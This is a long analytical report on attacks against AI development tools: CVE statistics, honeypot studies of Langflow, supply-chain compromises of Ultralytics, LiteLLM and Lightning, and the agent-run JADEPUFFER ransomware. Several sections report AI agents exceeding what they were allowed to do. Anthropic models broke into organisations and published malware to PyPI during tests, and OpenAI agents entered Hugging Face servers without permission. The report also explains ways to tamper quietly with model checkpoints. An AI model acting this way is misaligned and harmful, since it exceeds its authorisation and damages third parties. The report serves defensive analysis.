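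Whether 6% is high depends on which Trend Micro count is right. If AI products had 4.4% of all CVEs, as in the company's larger count for 2025, attackers exploited their flaws only slightly more often than expected. If they had about 2%, as in the smaller count, their share of exploited flaws was nearly three times their share of published ones. Both comparisons are rough because the periods differ and each company defines "AI product" differently. VulnCheck, for example, includes Budibase, which companies also use to build ordinary internal applications.

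The figures also depend on who is watching for attacks. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck's own decoy servers recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws. Robotics simulators may therefore be absent from the list because of a lack of monitoring.

The 6% figure is based on the number of flaws exploited, not the number of attacks or victims. A flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used against thousands of servers.

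### Why the totals can mislead

The number of flaws on public record depends on three things:

published flaws = flaws in the software × share that people find × share that they publish

Suppose a group of tools contains 1,000 flaws, researchers find 10% of them, and half of those receive CVEs. The public record then contains 50 flaws. If researchers find 20% the next year, the record will contain 100, even though the software has not changed.

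Google systematically audited TensorFlow in 2021. Girnus and colleagues counted 194 AI-related CVEs in 2020 and 539 in 2021, and they attribute the increase to the audit. In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws published in 2021.

People now have more reasons to look for flaws in AI tools. Huntr pays for them, and the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025. Girnus and colleagues expect more discoveries because reports have usually surged after the contest added a new category.

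AI has also made searching for flaws easier. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help in all kinds of software. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, the total number of CVEs for the year was running more than 46% above forecast because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. The number of flaws recorded in AI tools would probably have risen in 2026 even if their code had stayed the same.

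Keyword searches can also inflate the totals. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the US vulnerability database for "MCP" and found 116 entries, but only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers, the subject of the study. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) used a wider set of terms, including "gpt", "claude" and "embeddings", and found 295 security advisories on GitHub. A broader search misses fewer relevant flaws but includes more software only slightly connected to AI.

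These choices even change which problem appears to be the most common.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Developers' posts about AI projects | Incompatibility, in 35% of posts |
| Wang and colleagues | Flaws in language-model tools | Path traversal, 23% |
| Liu and colleagues | Flaws in packages that language-model projects use | Denial of service, 29% |
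| Girnus and colleagues | AI-related CVEs that specify a kind of flaw | Cross-site scripting, 9% |

Denial of service means making a program unavailable, and cross-site scripting means making a web page run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. TensorFlow, a machine-learning package, helps explain the third row, because most of the denial-of-service flaws were in such packages. No row reliably shows which flaws to fix first in a particular tool.

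Raw totals also don't account for how much code a tool contains or how many people use it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 897 CVEs that developers mentioned in the GitHub discussions of 94 machine-learning projects. Some of these may be flaws in libraries the projects use rather than in the projects themselves. The study proposes dividing each tool's vulnerabilities by its total number of reported incidents, because raw counts can be unfair to widely used tools. That could adjust for how much attention a tool receives, but it would not measure flaws per line of code or the number of installations at risk.

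### Are AI tools worse than comparable software?

Liu and colleagues come closest to answering this question by comparing the 890 flaws they studied with 1,396 vulnerability reports from an earlier study of Python packages generally. Half of the flaws in the language-model projects' packages had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in the Python study. High-severity flaws also made up a larger share, at 30% compared with 25%.

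The difference in severity is less worrying than it looks, because the language-model projects' packages had larger shares of both the least and the most severe flaws. Low-severity flaws made up 17.5% of the flaws in those packages, while the published percentages imply at most 10.6% in the Python study.

The longer delay could mean that fewer people check AI packages, as Liu and colleagues suggest. But auditing an old package can also raise the median, because it uncovers many flaws that have been there for years. TensorFlow had enough flaws to raise the median in this way. The Python study also appeared two years earlier, which left less time for long-hidden flaws to be found and included. The language-model group is also a poor sample of AI software, because it contains general packages such as Django. The comparison therefore does not show that AI tools are less secure.

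A fair test would search equally hard for flaws in matched pairs of AI and non-AI tools, such as Langflow and an automation tool that does not use language models, or Ray and a general-purpose job scheduler. Researchers should choose the pairs before looking at the tools' security records and confirm every finding by hand.

Studies that count flaws across many tools should report flaws per 100,000 lines of code separately from the number of exposed installations. A well-written tool that is widely used may put more people at risk than a small, badly written one with few users.

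Two teams working independently could also estimate how many flaws both had missed. If one team found 20 flaws, the other found 15, and five were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. Together the teams would have found 30, leaving about 30 undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the most easily detected flaws first.

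The researchers would also have to record insecure default settings that CVE counts can miss, such as Ray's optional login.

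## What decoy servers and internet scans show

Security companies use internet scans to estimate how many AI tools strangers can reach, and decoy servers (honeypots) to learn what intruders do once they get in. The most detailed honeypot studies of AI tools are all about Langflow, so they provide little information about robotics simulators or training libraries.

### How many servers can strangers reach?

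An internet scanner sends requests to many addresses and looks for replies that identify a program and sometimes its version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanning company Censys could see about 7,000 Langflow servers, most of them in North America. According to the software company Hexnode, that figure appears to include historical records, so fewer servers may be online on any one day.

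Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck found only "hundreds" of Langflow servers that were both online and vulnerable. This is consistent with the larger Censys figure, which also includes patched servers. If "hundreds" means 500, about 7% of the exposed servers had a flaw that VulnCheck could detect. That is surprisingly low, since one of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list affected every version up to 1.10.0 with default settings. VulnCheck may not check for every flaw, or most owners who put Langflow online may turn off automatic login, as Sunkavally found in 2025.

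Estimates for n8n differ more. The security company Cyera estimated that 100,000 servers were affected when it published the Ni8mare flaw in January 2026, a figure repeated in CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, found almost 60,000 still vulnerable. Censys counted 26,512.

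*New Vulnerability in n8n* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cyera's reference to "locally deployed instances", which may include servers on private networks that outside scans cannot reach. Censys searched its records for copies of n8n older than version 1.121.0, so it would have missed servers that hid their version. It would also have included some servers running versions older than 1.65.0, which did not have the flaw. Scan counts can also differ because one machine may have several addresses, and several copies of n8n may share one address.

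An attacker could not necessarily take over all of these servers, because Ni8mare requires a certain kind of form and a version number does not show whether a server has one. The scans are better for showing that tens of thousands of owners had not installed an update than for estimating how many were in immediate danger.

### A mining gang on TrendAI's decoys

TrendAI ran decoy Langflow servers from 13 May 2025 to 31 July 2026 and examined the requests to one endpoint, the code checker that could run a stranger's code. It recorded 1,180 such requests from 70 internet addresses, or fewer than three a day across all the decoys.

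TrendAI first sorted the requests by what they seemed meant to do. Thirty-three tried to read the server's list of user accounts, and another 33 only printed a marker to confirm that the code had run. More than half, 636, matched none of the eight patterns the company was looking for. It learned more from the same kind of settings record that appeared in 586 of the requests, all of which came from three addresses. TrendAI traced them to a single operation that installs cryptocurrency-mining software, which it named LF3, so about half of the apparent interest in these decoys came from one group.

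LF3's operator took over one decoy in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and a second decoy in July 2026. In August the operator held a remote-control session for about 14 minutes before mining began. In January the operator listed the programs running on the server, shut down five that belonged to two rival gangs, and left a third rival's connection open. An attempt to gain full control of the machine failed, but the mining software ran without full control and set up a loop to reinstall itself every three minutes. TrendAI warns that a defender who saw only the failed attempt might wrongly conclude that the whole attack had failed.

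The mining program and the tool for gaining full control were both unmodified public software, several years old. VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many virus scanners, still had no record of either.

In January the same operator also attacked a neighbouring decoy with the same three requests. That decoy refused to give an anonymous visitor a login token, and the attack failed. This suggests that turning off automatic login may protect a server. TrendAI did not call the setting decisive, because it could not tell from its records whether the successful attacks had needed the token. It also saw no request for a token before the July break-in. Researchers could test the setting's effect by putting many identical decoys online and turning automatic login off on a randomly chosen half.

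TrendAI's study also casts doubt on counts of attacks by CVE number. Three Langflow CVEs involve this endpoint, and attacks on them look the same from outside. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know the server's version and whether the attacker had logged in. One of the three is CVE-2026-0768, so the attackers Arghire reported may have done something new or sent the old request to newer servers.

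### Two longer visits

On 12 May 2026, Reiter and colleagues put online one of VulnCheck's vulnerable copies of Langflow, version 1.6.9. An intruder opened a command session eight days later and installed remote-access software over the following days. On 30 May the intruder ran a program that collected credentials for 20 seconds and sent them to another server.

VulnCheck's staff investigated on 8 June and found the machine still connected to the intruder's control channel. The flaw the intruder had used, CVE-2026-5027, has the same date in the company's list of exploited flaws. It was therefore publicly recorded as exploited 19 days after the first command session, even though the server existed only to attract attackers.

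Another intruder broke into a different decoy on 22 April but did not start mining cryptocurrency until 29 May. On 10 June the intruder turned off the machine's audit log, creating what Reiter and colleagues call a "forensic blind spot". The next event in their timeline is 13 days later. The intruder then used the decoy to search for other targets and moved on to another machine.

An intruder would have had plenty of time to alter a checkpoint on either machine. A log could also be missing on a real server. Mining is easy to notice because it uses so much computing power, but an owner who finds and removes the mining software may have no record of what else the intruder did.

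VulnCheck has recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on its decoys through three Langflow flaws. This is about 13 times TrendAI's figure, but the figures can't be used to compare how attractive the decoys were, because the companies watched different flaws and one intruder can succeed many times on the same server.

### New flaws, old flaws and a state-linked group

Attackers exploited a critical Langflow flaw within 20 hours, according to the cloud security company Sysdig. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) links to a March report of this finding. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in the endpoint for public workflows. Patching promptly would not have helped, because version 1.8.2 did not contain the promised fix.

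Such speed is common. According to VulnCheck, about 23% of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 had evidence of an attack on or before the day the CVE appeared. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers also keep using flaws long after a fix is available. They were still breaking into Langflow through CVE-2025-3248 in July 2026, 15 months after the developers fixed it.

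Official lists can take months to include flaws that intruders are already using on decoys. By August 2026, VulnCheck listed 12 exploited Langflow flaws, and CISA listed six of them. CISA added one of the six, CVE-2026-0770, five months after VulnCheck did. CISA's list did not include CVE-2026-5027 or CVE-2026-0769, though intruders had used both on VulnCheck's decoys. An owner who followed CISA's list would still have fixed CVE-2026-5027, because Hexnode reports that Langflow 1.9.0 fixed it, and owners had to install that version to fix CVE-2026-33017, which CISA did list.

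Some attackers are not after quick money. The Hacker News reported that MuddyWater, a hacking group sponsored by the Iranian state, had exploited CVE-2025-34291, a failure in Langflow to check which website a request came from. This shows that a state-linked group found Langflow servers worth attacking, but it is not evidence that the group was interested in models, since spies more often target credentials like those stored in a workflow builder.

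### An AI agent on a Langflow server

In July 2026 Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a large language model. In *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the name refers to the operator behind the attack, though many later reports use it for the AI agent.

The agent entered a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248 and sent more than 600 short programs over the whole operation. It searched for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied the contents of Langflow's database and looked for other services it could reach from there. One was a file store that still accepted its default password. The store also contained backups and machine-learning files, but the agent concentrated on the settings and a file of credentials.

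The main target was a different server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for an organisation's other software. The agent already had the password for the database's most powerful account, and Clark could not tell where the password came from. The agent encrypted 1,342 settings entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It then began deleting entire databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

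Paying the ransom would probably have achieved nothing, because the agent's program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. The operator might still have the key if the agent logged everything its programs displayed, but nothing in the attack suggests a plan to give it back.

The Langflow server was almost certainly a honeypot, though Clark never calls it one. Clark says that a stolen file was saved "inside the jail", meaning a closed-off environment, and that the server contained text planted for an intruder to read. Sysdig recorded every program the agent sent, and the same flaw was still open on the server when the agent returned later in July. So the file store and its machine-learning files were probably bait too.

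Sysdig describes the database server as a real organisation's production system, but observed it only through the programs that the agent ran from the Langflow server. The database server seems to have returned real responses to these programs. For example, the agent rewrote its ransom note to include the exact number of encrypted entries, and when a command to delete a database failed, it worked out why and tried again. The agent was probably attacking a working database, but there is no independent confirmation of the damage. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* notes that Sysdig did not name the victim, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware* notes that most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig's research.

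### How much did the agent do by itself?

Clark's first piece of evidence for an autonomous agent is that the programs contained long comments explaining each step, including which databases would be the most profitable to destroy. People rarely write such comments in a program they will use once, but language models routinely do. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show who decided to run it, because a person can ask a chatbot for a program and paste it in.

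At one point the agent created an administrator account on the Nacos server but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a 15-line program that deleted the account and recreated it with a different method of encoding the password, and the next login worked. A person with a good coding assistant might respond this quickly once. But hundreds of programs in a short period, many of them based on the result of the one before, more likely came from an agent that ran its own commands.

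The planted text may be the strongest evidence. According to Clark, the agent did something that made sense only if it had understood the text, and it did so again in sessions weeks apart. An ordinary attack script would have ignored a sentence in English. However, Clark does not publish the text or say what the agent did, perhaps to keep the trick working, so outsiders can't judge how convincing the evidence is.

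Clark also considers where the ransom note's Bitcoin address came from, but doesn't reach a conclusion. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it also works and has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, so the operator may have chosen it.

Sysdig later clarified that the attack was less autonomous than its first report suggested. A person set up the servers, chose the victim and provided the first credentials, which came from an earlier break-in, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*. That break-in is probably where the database password came from. The agent therefore did not choose the victim, which is the step that matters most for predicting who will be attacked.

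Aaron Walton of the security company Expel had objected to the early coverage on similar grounds. In comments quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he argued that people were forgetting the human operator, who looked like an amateur. A competent extortionist would have kept the encryption key and provided their own Bitcoin address. Walton worried that blaming the AI would draw attention away from somebody who could be held responsible.

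Clark and Walton both think that a model carried out the intrusion and that its techniques were not new, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Clark worries that unskilled people can now attempt attacks that used to require skill, and an amateur operator fits that concern. Sysdig has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells protection against such attacks and promotes its own term, "agentic threat actor", for operators of this kind.

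Later attacks may be harder to classify. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. A person carried out some parts of the attack and an AI agent carried out others. The attack did not involve AI development tools, but it suggests that asking how much the person and the agent each did will be more useful than asking whether an attack was autonomous.

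### Ransomware for model files

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported on 20 July that the agent had returned to the same Langflow server and this time tried to install ENCFORGE, ransomware that encrypts files with any of about 180 extensions. These include those commonly used for checkpoints, training datasets, and vector indexes, which AI applications use to find documents with similar meanings. The list also includes Safetensors files. That format protects against malicious code, but it doesn't prevent the files from being encrypted.

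Sysdig calls ENCFORGE ransomware built for AI infrastructure. The list of file endings only partly supports this. Clark identifies 22 of them as model or data formats, but the rest include Apple documents and stored passwords. The program's instructions are better evidence. They explain how an operator can add file types, and their example is a format for small add-ons that adapt a language model to a new task. This shows that the instructions were written with AI developers in mind, whether by a person or a model.

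ENCFORGE handles its keys better than the first attack did. It encrypts the files with a secret key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the operator holds the matching private key, and could in principle use it to restore the files of a victim who paid. The program can't send files over a network, so it can't steal a model, and Clark saw no sign that the agent had stolen one by other means.

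Clark's report contains no evidence that ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The agent tried to download the program, then found that the file was missing. It had probably used the wrong file name, since Sysdig's researchers later found ENCFORGE on the attacker's server under a slightly different one. The agent apparently never detected the mistake. It spent about five and a half minutes writing scripts to break out of Langflow's container, copy ENCFORGE to the main machine and run it there. But the final script would have copied the program from the folder the agent had just found empty. The script ended by counting the encrypted files, but Clark does not report a count.

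Mascellino nevertheless wrote that the agent ran the encryption on the main machine. Clark's wording suggests this, because it describes what the final script was designed to do and calls the escape from the container "working". The safest conclusion is that somebody built ransomware for model files and an agent tried to use it on a decoy. Clark presents the agent's change of plan as a sign of intelligence, which it may be, although a person would probably have checked the file name first.

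Clark estimates that replacing a company's specially trained model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000, mostly for repeated training runs and engineers' time. The report also says that encrypted models cannot be restored, but this is true only if there is no copy. An owner with a backup can restore the model like any other file, losing only the training done since the backup was made. A team that keeps its only checkpoints and its training data on one machine could lose both.

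Clark links the two attacks because their ransom notes gave the same contact address. Sysdig had already published that address, so someone else could have copied it, though a copycat would have sent victims to a rival. Both attacks also came from the same internet address, which makes a single operator likely.

### Who attacks a decoy?

The intruders in these studies mined cryptocurrency, stole credentials, used the servers to reach other machines, destroyed a database for ransom and tried to encrypt model files. TrendAI also mentions attackers who added Langflow servers to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that flood websites with traffic. None of the studies reports anyone secretly altering a model, its training data or a workflow.

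This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the studies describe only four operators in detail (the LF3 gang, VulnCheck's two intruders and JADEPUFFER). If one in ten intruders altered models, there would be a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of these four did. Researchers would need to watch 29 intruders without seeing any of them alter a model to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten do.

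Even 29 intruders would not be enough if they were the wrong kind. Decoys mostly attract people who scan the internet for any server with a particular flaw. Someone who wanted to change a particular company's robot policy would start with that company, perhaps by deceiving an employee, and would have no reason to visit an anonymous Langflow server. A public decoy also would not record an attack on a training cluster inside a private network, where most valuable checkpoints are kept.

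The decoys also gave intruders little reason to alter a model, because nobody relies on a model hosted on a decoy. This makes it interesting that the agent chose credentials over machine-learning files in Sysdig's file store, but that choice reflects one operator's instructions and one set of bait.

Researchers could build a better test by setting up a decoy that looks like a small robotics company's training server. New checkpoints would appear every night, and the server would hold a write token for a registry where the company seems to publish its control policies. Before putting the decoy online, the researchers would record a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if the file does, and store the fingerprints on another machine. They could then detect a changed weight even if the intruder had turned off the logs. The difficult part would be making the company look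 worth attacking, because the most careful attackers would check whether it had any customers.

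## Incidents in which the tools themselves were tampered with

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker hides hostile code in trusted software. Victims install it themselves, even on private training clusters, so the attacker does not need to find their machines. Between December 2024 and April 2026, attackers compromised three widely used AI packages this way: the vision library Ultralytics, the model gateway LiteLLM and the training library Lightning. The hostile code mined cryptocurrency or stole credentials. Investigators reported no altered models, although the attackers had opportunities to alter them.

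All three packages have public source code on GitHub, but most users install a packaged copy from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish Python software. A project's build system, which automatically tests and packages the code, usually makes that copy and holds the credential for publishing it. PyPI does not require the copy to match the source, so someone who controls the build system or has the credential can change what users install without changing the code on GitHub.

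### Ultralytics and the command in a branch name

Ultralytics makes a library for recognising objects in images with its YOLO models. On 4 December 2024, a GitHub user proposed two changes to one of the company's repositories. Each proposed change sits in a branch, a named, separate line of the code, and this user had put a command in the branch name. The build system treated the name as part of a script and ran the command. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) investigated the attack for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

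The attacker then used the build system's cache, which stores files for reuse to save time. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), hostile code from the cache got into the package during the build. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours. It adds that version 8.3.42, released three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, contained the same code and was available for an hour. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* quotes a comment by the company's founder, Glenn Jocher, that there seemed to be "malicious code injection in the pypi deployment workflow itself".

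The developers released two clean versions, but on 7 December the attacker published two more malicious ones, this time using an old publishing token that still worked rather than the build system. PyPI's staff thought the token might be left over from before the project switched to short-lived credentials. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, blamed the developers for not replacing tokens after the first attack.

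Three of the four versions installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The other, 8.3.45, sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Nobody knows how many people installed the bad versions, but Schulz and colleagues could read some of the stolen data because the attacker had sent it to a free public service. The service kept only the first 100 messages at each address, and the address for Linux machines filled in 43 seconds. Each run of the code sent two messages, so those 100 messages came from about 50 runs, 44 of them on GitHub's build machines. Other projects' build systems were therefore among the first victims, and some of them may have held publishing credentials too.

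Users noticed that their processors were running at full capacity, and Google banned some users from its Colab notebook service for suspected abuse. Someone also noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub.

The attacker had edited the file that defines the YOLO model class and added a function to the file that handles downloads. With a few different lines, they could have changed the model's detections or given users different weights. Schulz and colleagues found no sign that they did either. Scanners on the Hugging Face Hub had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious, but the researchers considered these false alarms because the models' pickle files only looked up one of the library's own functions. A user could have discovered any change to the package's code by comparing it with the code on GitHub, but fewer people would have had a reason to do so without the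 overworked processors and the bans.

### LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner

LiteLLM's developers lost their publishing credentials through Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Their build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account of the incident, says that a compromised copy probably ran during a scan. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read them.

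At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. Neither version had a release on GitHub. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both contained code to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypt them and send them to the attackers. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. It also tried to spread across Kubernetes clusters, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

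FutureSearch, which sells an AI research service, found the attack because the malware had a bug. The malware started a new copy of Python, which triggered the malware again, and so on until one engineer's laptop was running 11,000 processes and froze. A code editor plug-in had fetched LiteLLM without the engineer asking for it, six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude first concluded that the suspicious commands were "not malware" and blamed a runaway loop in its own software. After the engineer told it to keep looking, it found the malicious file 27 minutes into the investigation. FutureSearch published a warning on its website 70 minutes after the upload went online. By 13:03, the LiteLLM owner's account had closed a public warning on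 GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion.

LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure must be closer to the truth, because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload and the same time PyPI received its first report. Anyone who checked only the logs from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection, although LiteLLM did advise users to check everything up to 16:00.

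PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so nearly half of those installations must have been fetching the latest version instead of a pinned one. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pins the versions it installs.

Other estimates of the attack's reach are hard to reconcile. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads of "a compromised version", which may mean only one of the two compromised versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than three times the 119,000 downloads PyPI counted, so it probably includes pipelines that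 were at risk but never ran the hostile code. The number of victims could also be far lower than the number of downloads, since automated builds often download the same package repeatedly.

One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Meta then paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* that information from the breach later helped outsiders guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. The outsiders were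 then able to use the model, which requires much less access than changing its weights.

The published accounts describe only theft, but the attackers could also have altered models or their answers. Their code ran with the victim's permissions, so on a training machine it could have overwritten checkpoints. The stolen credentials may have included write tokens for model registries, which a thief could use weeks later from another computer. An intruder at a data supplier could try to change the examples that other companies use to train their models. The hostile code was in the main file of LiteLLM's gateway, where it could have changed a model's answers on their way to the user without changing the weights.

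Victims could find out whether they had installed a bad version, but not how the attackers had used the stolen credentials. The maintainers checked for earlier, quieter tampering by comparing 20 previous PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub, and all 20 matched. This is evidence about LiteLLM's own packages, but not about its users' models.

### Lightning, a training library that kept working

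The Lightning library handles model training. It feeds in the data, updates the weights and saves the checkpoints, so hostile code in the library is ideally placed to alter a model. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which contained a program that stole credentials.

According to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), when a user's program loaded Lightning, the library behaved as usual while a credential stealer ran in the background and hid its output. The stealer searched for credentials for GitHub, cloud services and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It could also add files to the victim's code repositories under the name "claude", so that the changes looked like the work of Anthropic's coding assistant. If the victim published JavaScript packages, the stealer could publish infected versions of them.

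Snyk thinks the attackers had a long-lived publishing token. The project had tried to release 2.6.2 in March but the upload had failed, and 2.6.3 did not exist on GitHub, so neither package seems to have come from the normal release process. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (2026) agrees that somebody used valid credentials, but notes that these could have come from a leaked token, a maintainer's account or a maintainer's computer. Lightning AI's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, still described the cause as under investigation on 12 May.

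Automated scanners flagged the packages about 18 minutes after publication, but warning the public took longer. People posted four warnings on the project's GitHub page, and an account that normally did routine jobs for the project closed each one within 15 minutes. One poster concluded that the attacker was closing them. A maintainer eventually replied that the team knew about the problem.

The advisory does not give a download count for the compromised versions. Lightning is published under two names, `lightning` and the older `pytorch-lightning`. The OSV database entry lists `pytorch-lightning` as affected, but Snyk found that the attack was on `lightning` and that `pytorch-lightning` was clean. The entry may therefore have sent some users to the wrong package.

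Neither Snyk nor Lightning AI mentions changes to anyone's weights. Victims had a fair chance of finding changes to their code, because GitHub keeps a history and Snyk told them which false name to search for. A folder of checkpoints usually has no such history. If the stealer had changed a few numbers each time Lightning saved a checkpoint, the altered file would have been the only version, and the owner would have had nothing to compare it with.

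### More packages, and one from an AI model

These attacks became much more frequent in the spring of 2026. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) compares six tampered PyPI uploads, five of them from March to May of that year. The May attack hit `mistralai`, which programs use to access Mistral's models, and `guardrails-ai`, which checks models' outputs. The attackers poisoned a build cache, as in the Ultralytics attack, then stole a short-lived token that the projects' genuine build system had obtained. Replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones would not have stopped them, and a record of where the packages came from might have looked normal.

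In July 2026, an AI model published a hostile package. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests because a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. GovTech reported that one of them, Mythos 5, uploaded malware it had written for the exercise to a public site, where 15 systems downloaded it in about an hour. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* explains that the site was PyPI and that one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the code and exposed the company's credentials.

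Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own tests. According to The Record, the company said that the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Because the discovery did not depend on the victims, this is unusually good evidence on whether they can detect intrusions. The evidence covers only a few organisations, but it suggests that some intrusions come to light only if the party responsible reports them.

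The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that Anthropic began that review after a similar incident at OpenAI, whose agents had entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. An intruder who enters some of Hugging Face's servers cannot necessarily replace models on the Hugging Face Hub.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

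In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that Anthropic had confirmed limited access. The agents got in through third-party software but did not tamper with it, so this was not a supply-chain compromise like the others. It still tests how well an AI company separates its everyday business software from its models.

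Anthropic and Cathedral agree that Cathedral breached Anthropic's systems but disagree about how serious the breach was. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents reached salary records and internal messages, and that some customers' contact and account details were exposed. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. Each had a reason to describe the breach as it did, since Cathedral gains attention if the breach is seen as serious and Anthropic would prefer it to be seen as minor.

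Anthropic also said that nobody had accessed its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff closed off the access the same day.

If this is right, Cathedral did not alter a model and the victim could tell, at least in part. It is less clear whether Cathedral could have altered one, because the fact that the agents did not access the weights does not show how close they came. Internal messages could also help an intruder plan a second attack, much as information from Mercor helped outsiders find Mythos. The word "some" leaves open how much Anthropic would have noticed if Cathedral had kept quiet.

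### Why the public record favours noisy attacks

Victims often discovered the tampering through a side effect, such as an overworked processor, a banned account or a frozen laptop. Ransomware like JADEPUFFER's is obvious to its victims, but a small change to a model might have no side effects.

Differences in how often attacks are discovered can greatly distort the record. Suppose attackers carry out 90 noisy attacks and 10 quiet ones, and people discover 80% of the noisy attacks but only 5% of the quiet ones. The public will hear of 72 noisy attacks and, on average, half a quiet one. Quiet attacks will then make up less than 1% of known cases, although their true share is 10%.

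Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) argues that the LiteLLM attackers would still be stealing credentials if they had written better code. That is probably too pessimistic, since scanners flagged Lightning's malware within 18 minutes even though it did not crash anything. Somebody would probably have caught the LiteLLM malware without the crash too, though perhaps after many more downloads.

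Lightning's attackers, however, made their package easier for scanners to detect. It contained 11 megabytes of scrambled JavaScript and downloaded another program to run it, which is very odd behaviour for a Python library. A two-line change to the way Lightning saves weights would look like ordinary code and would not need to contact an outside server. Comparing the package with the source code on GitHub could still expose the change, but only if somebody made the comparison and the attacker had not altered the code on GitHub as well.

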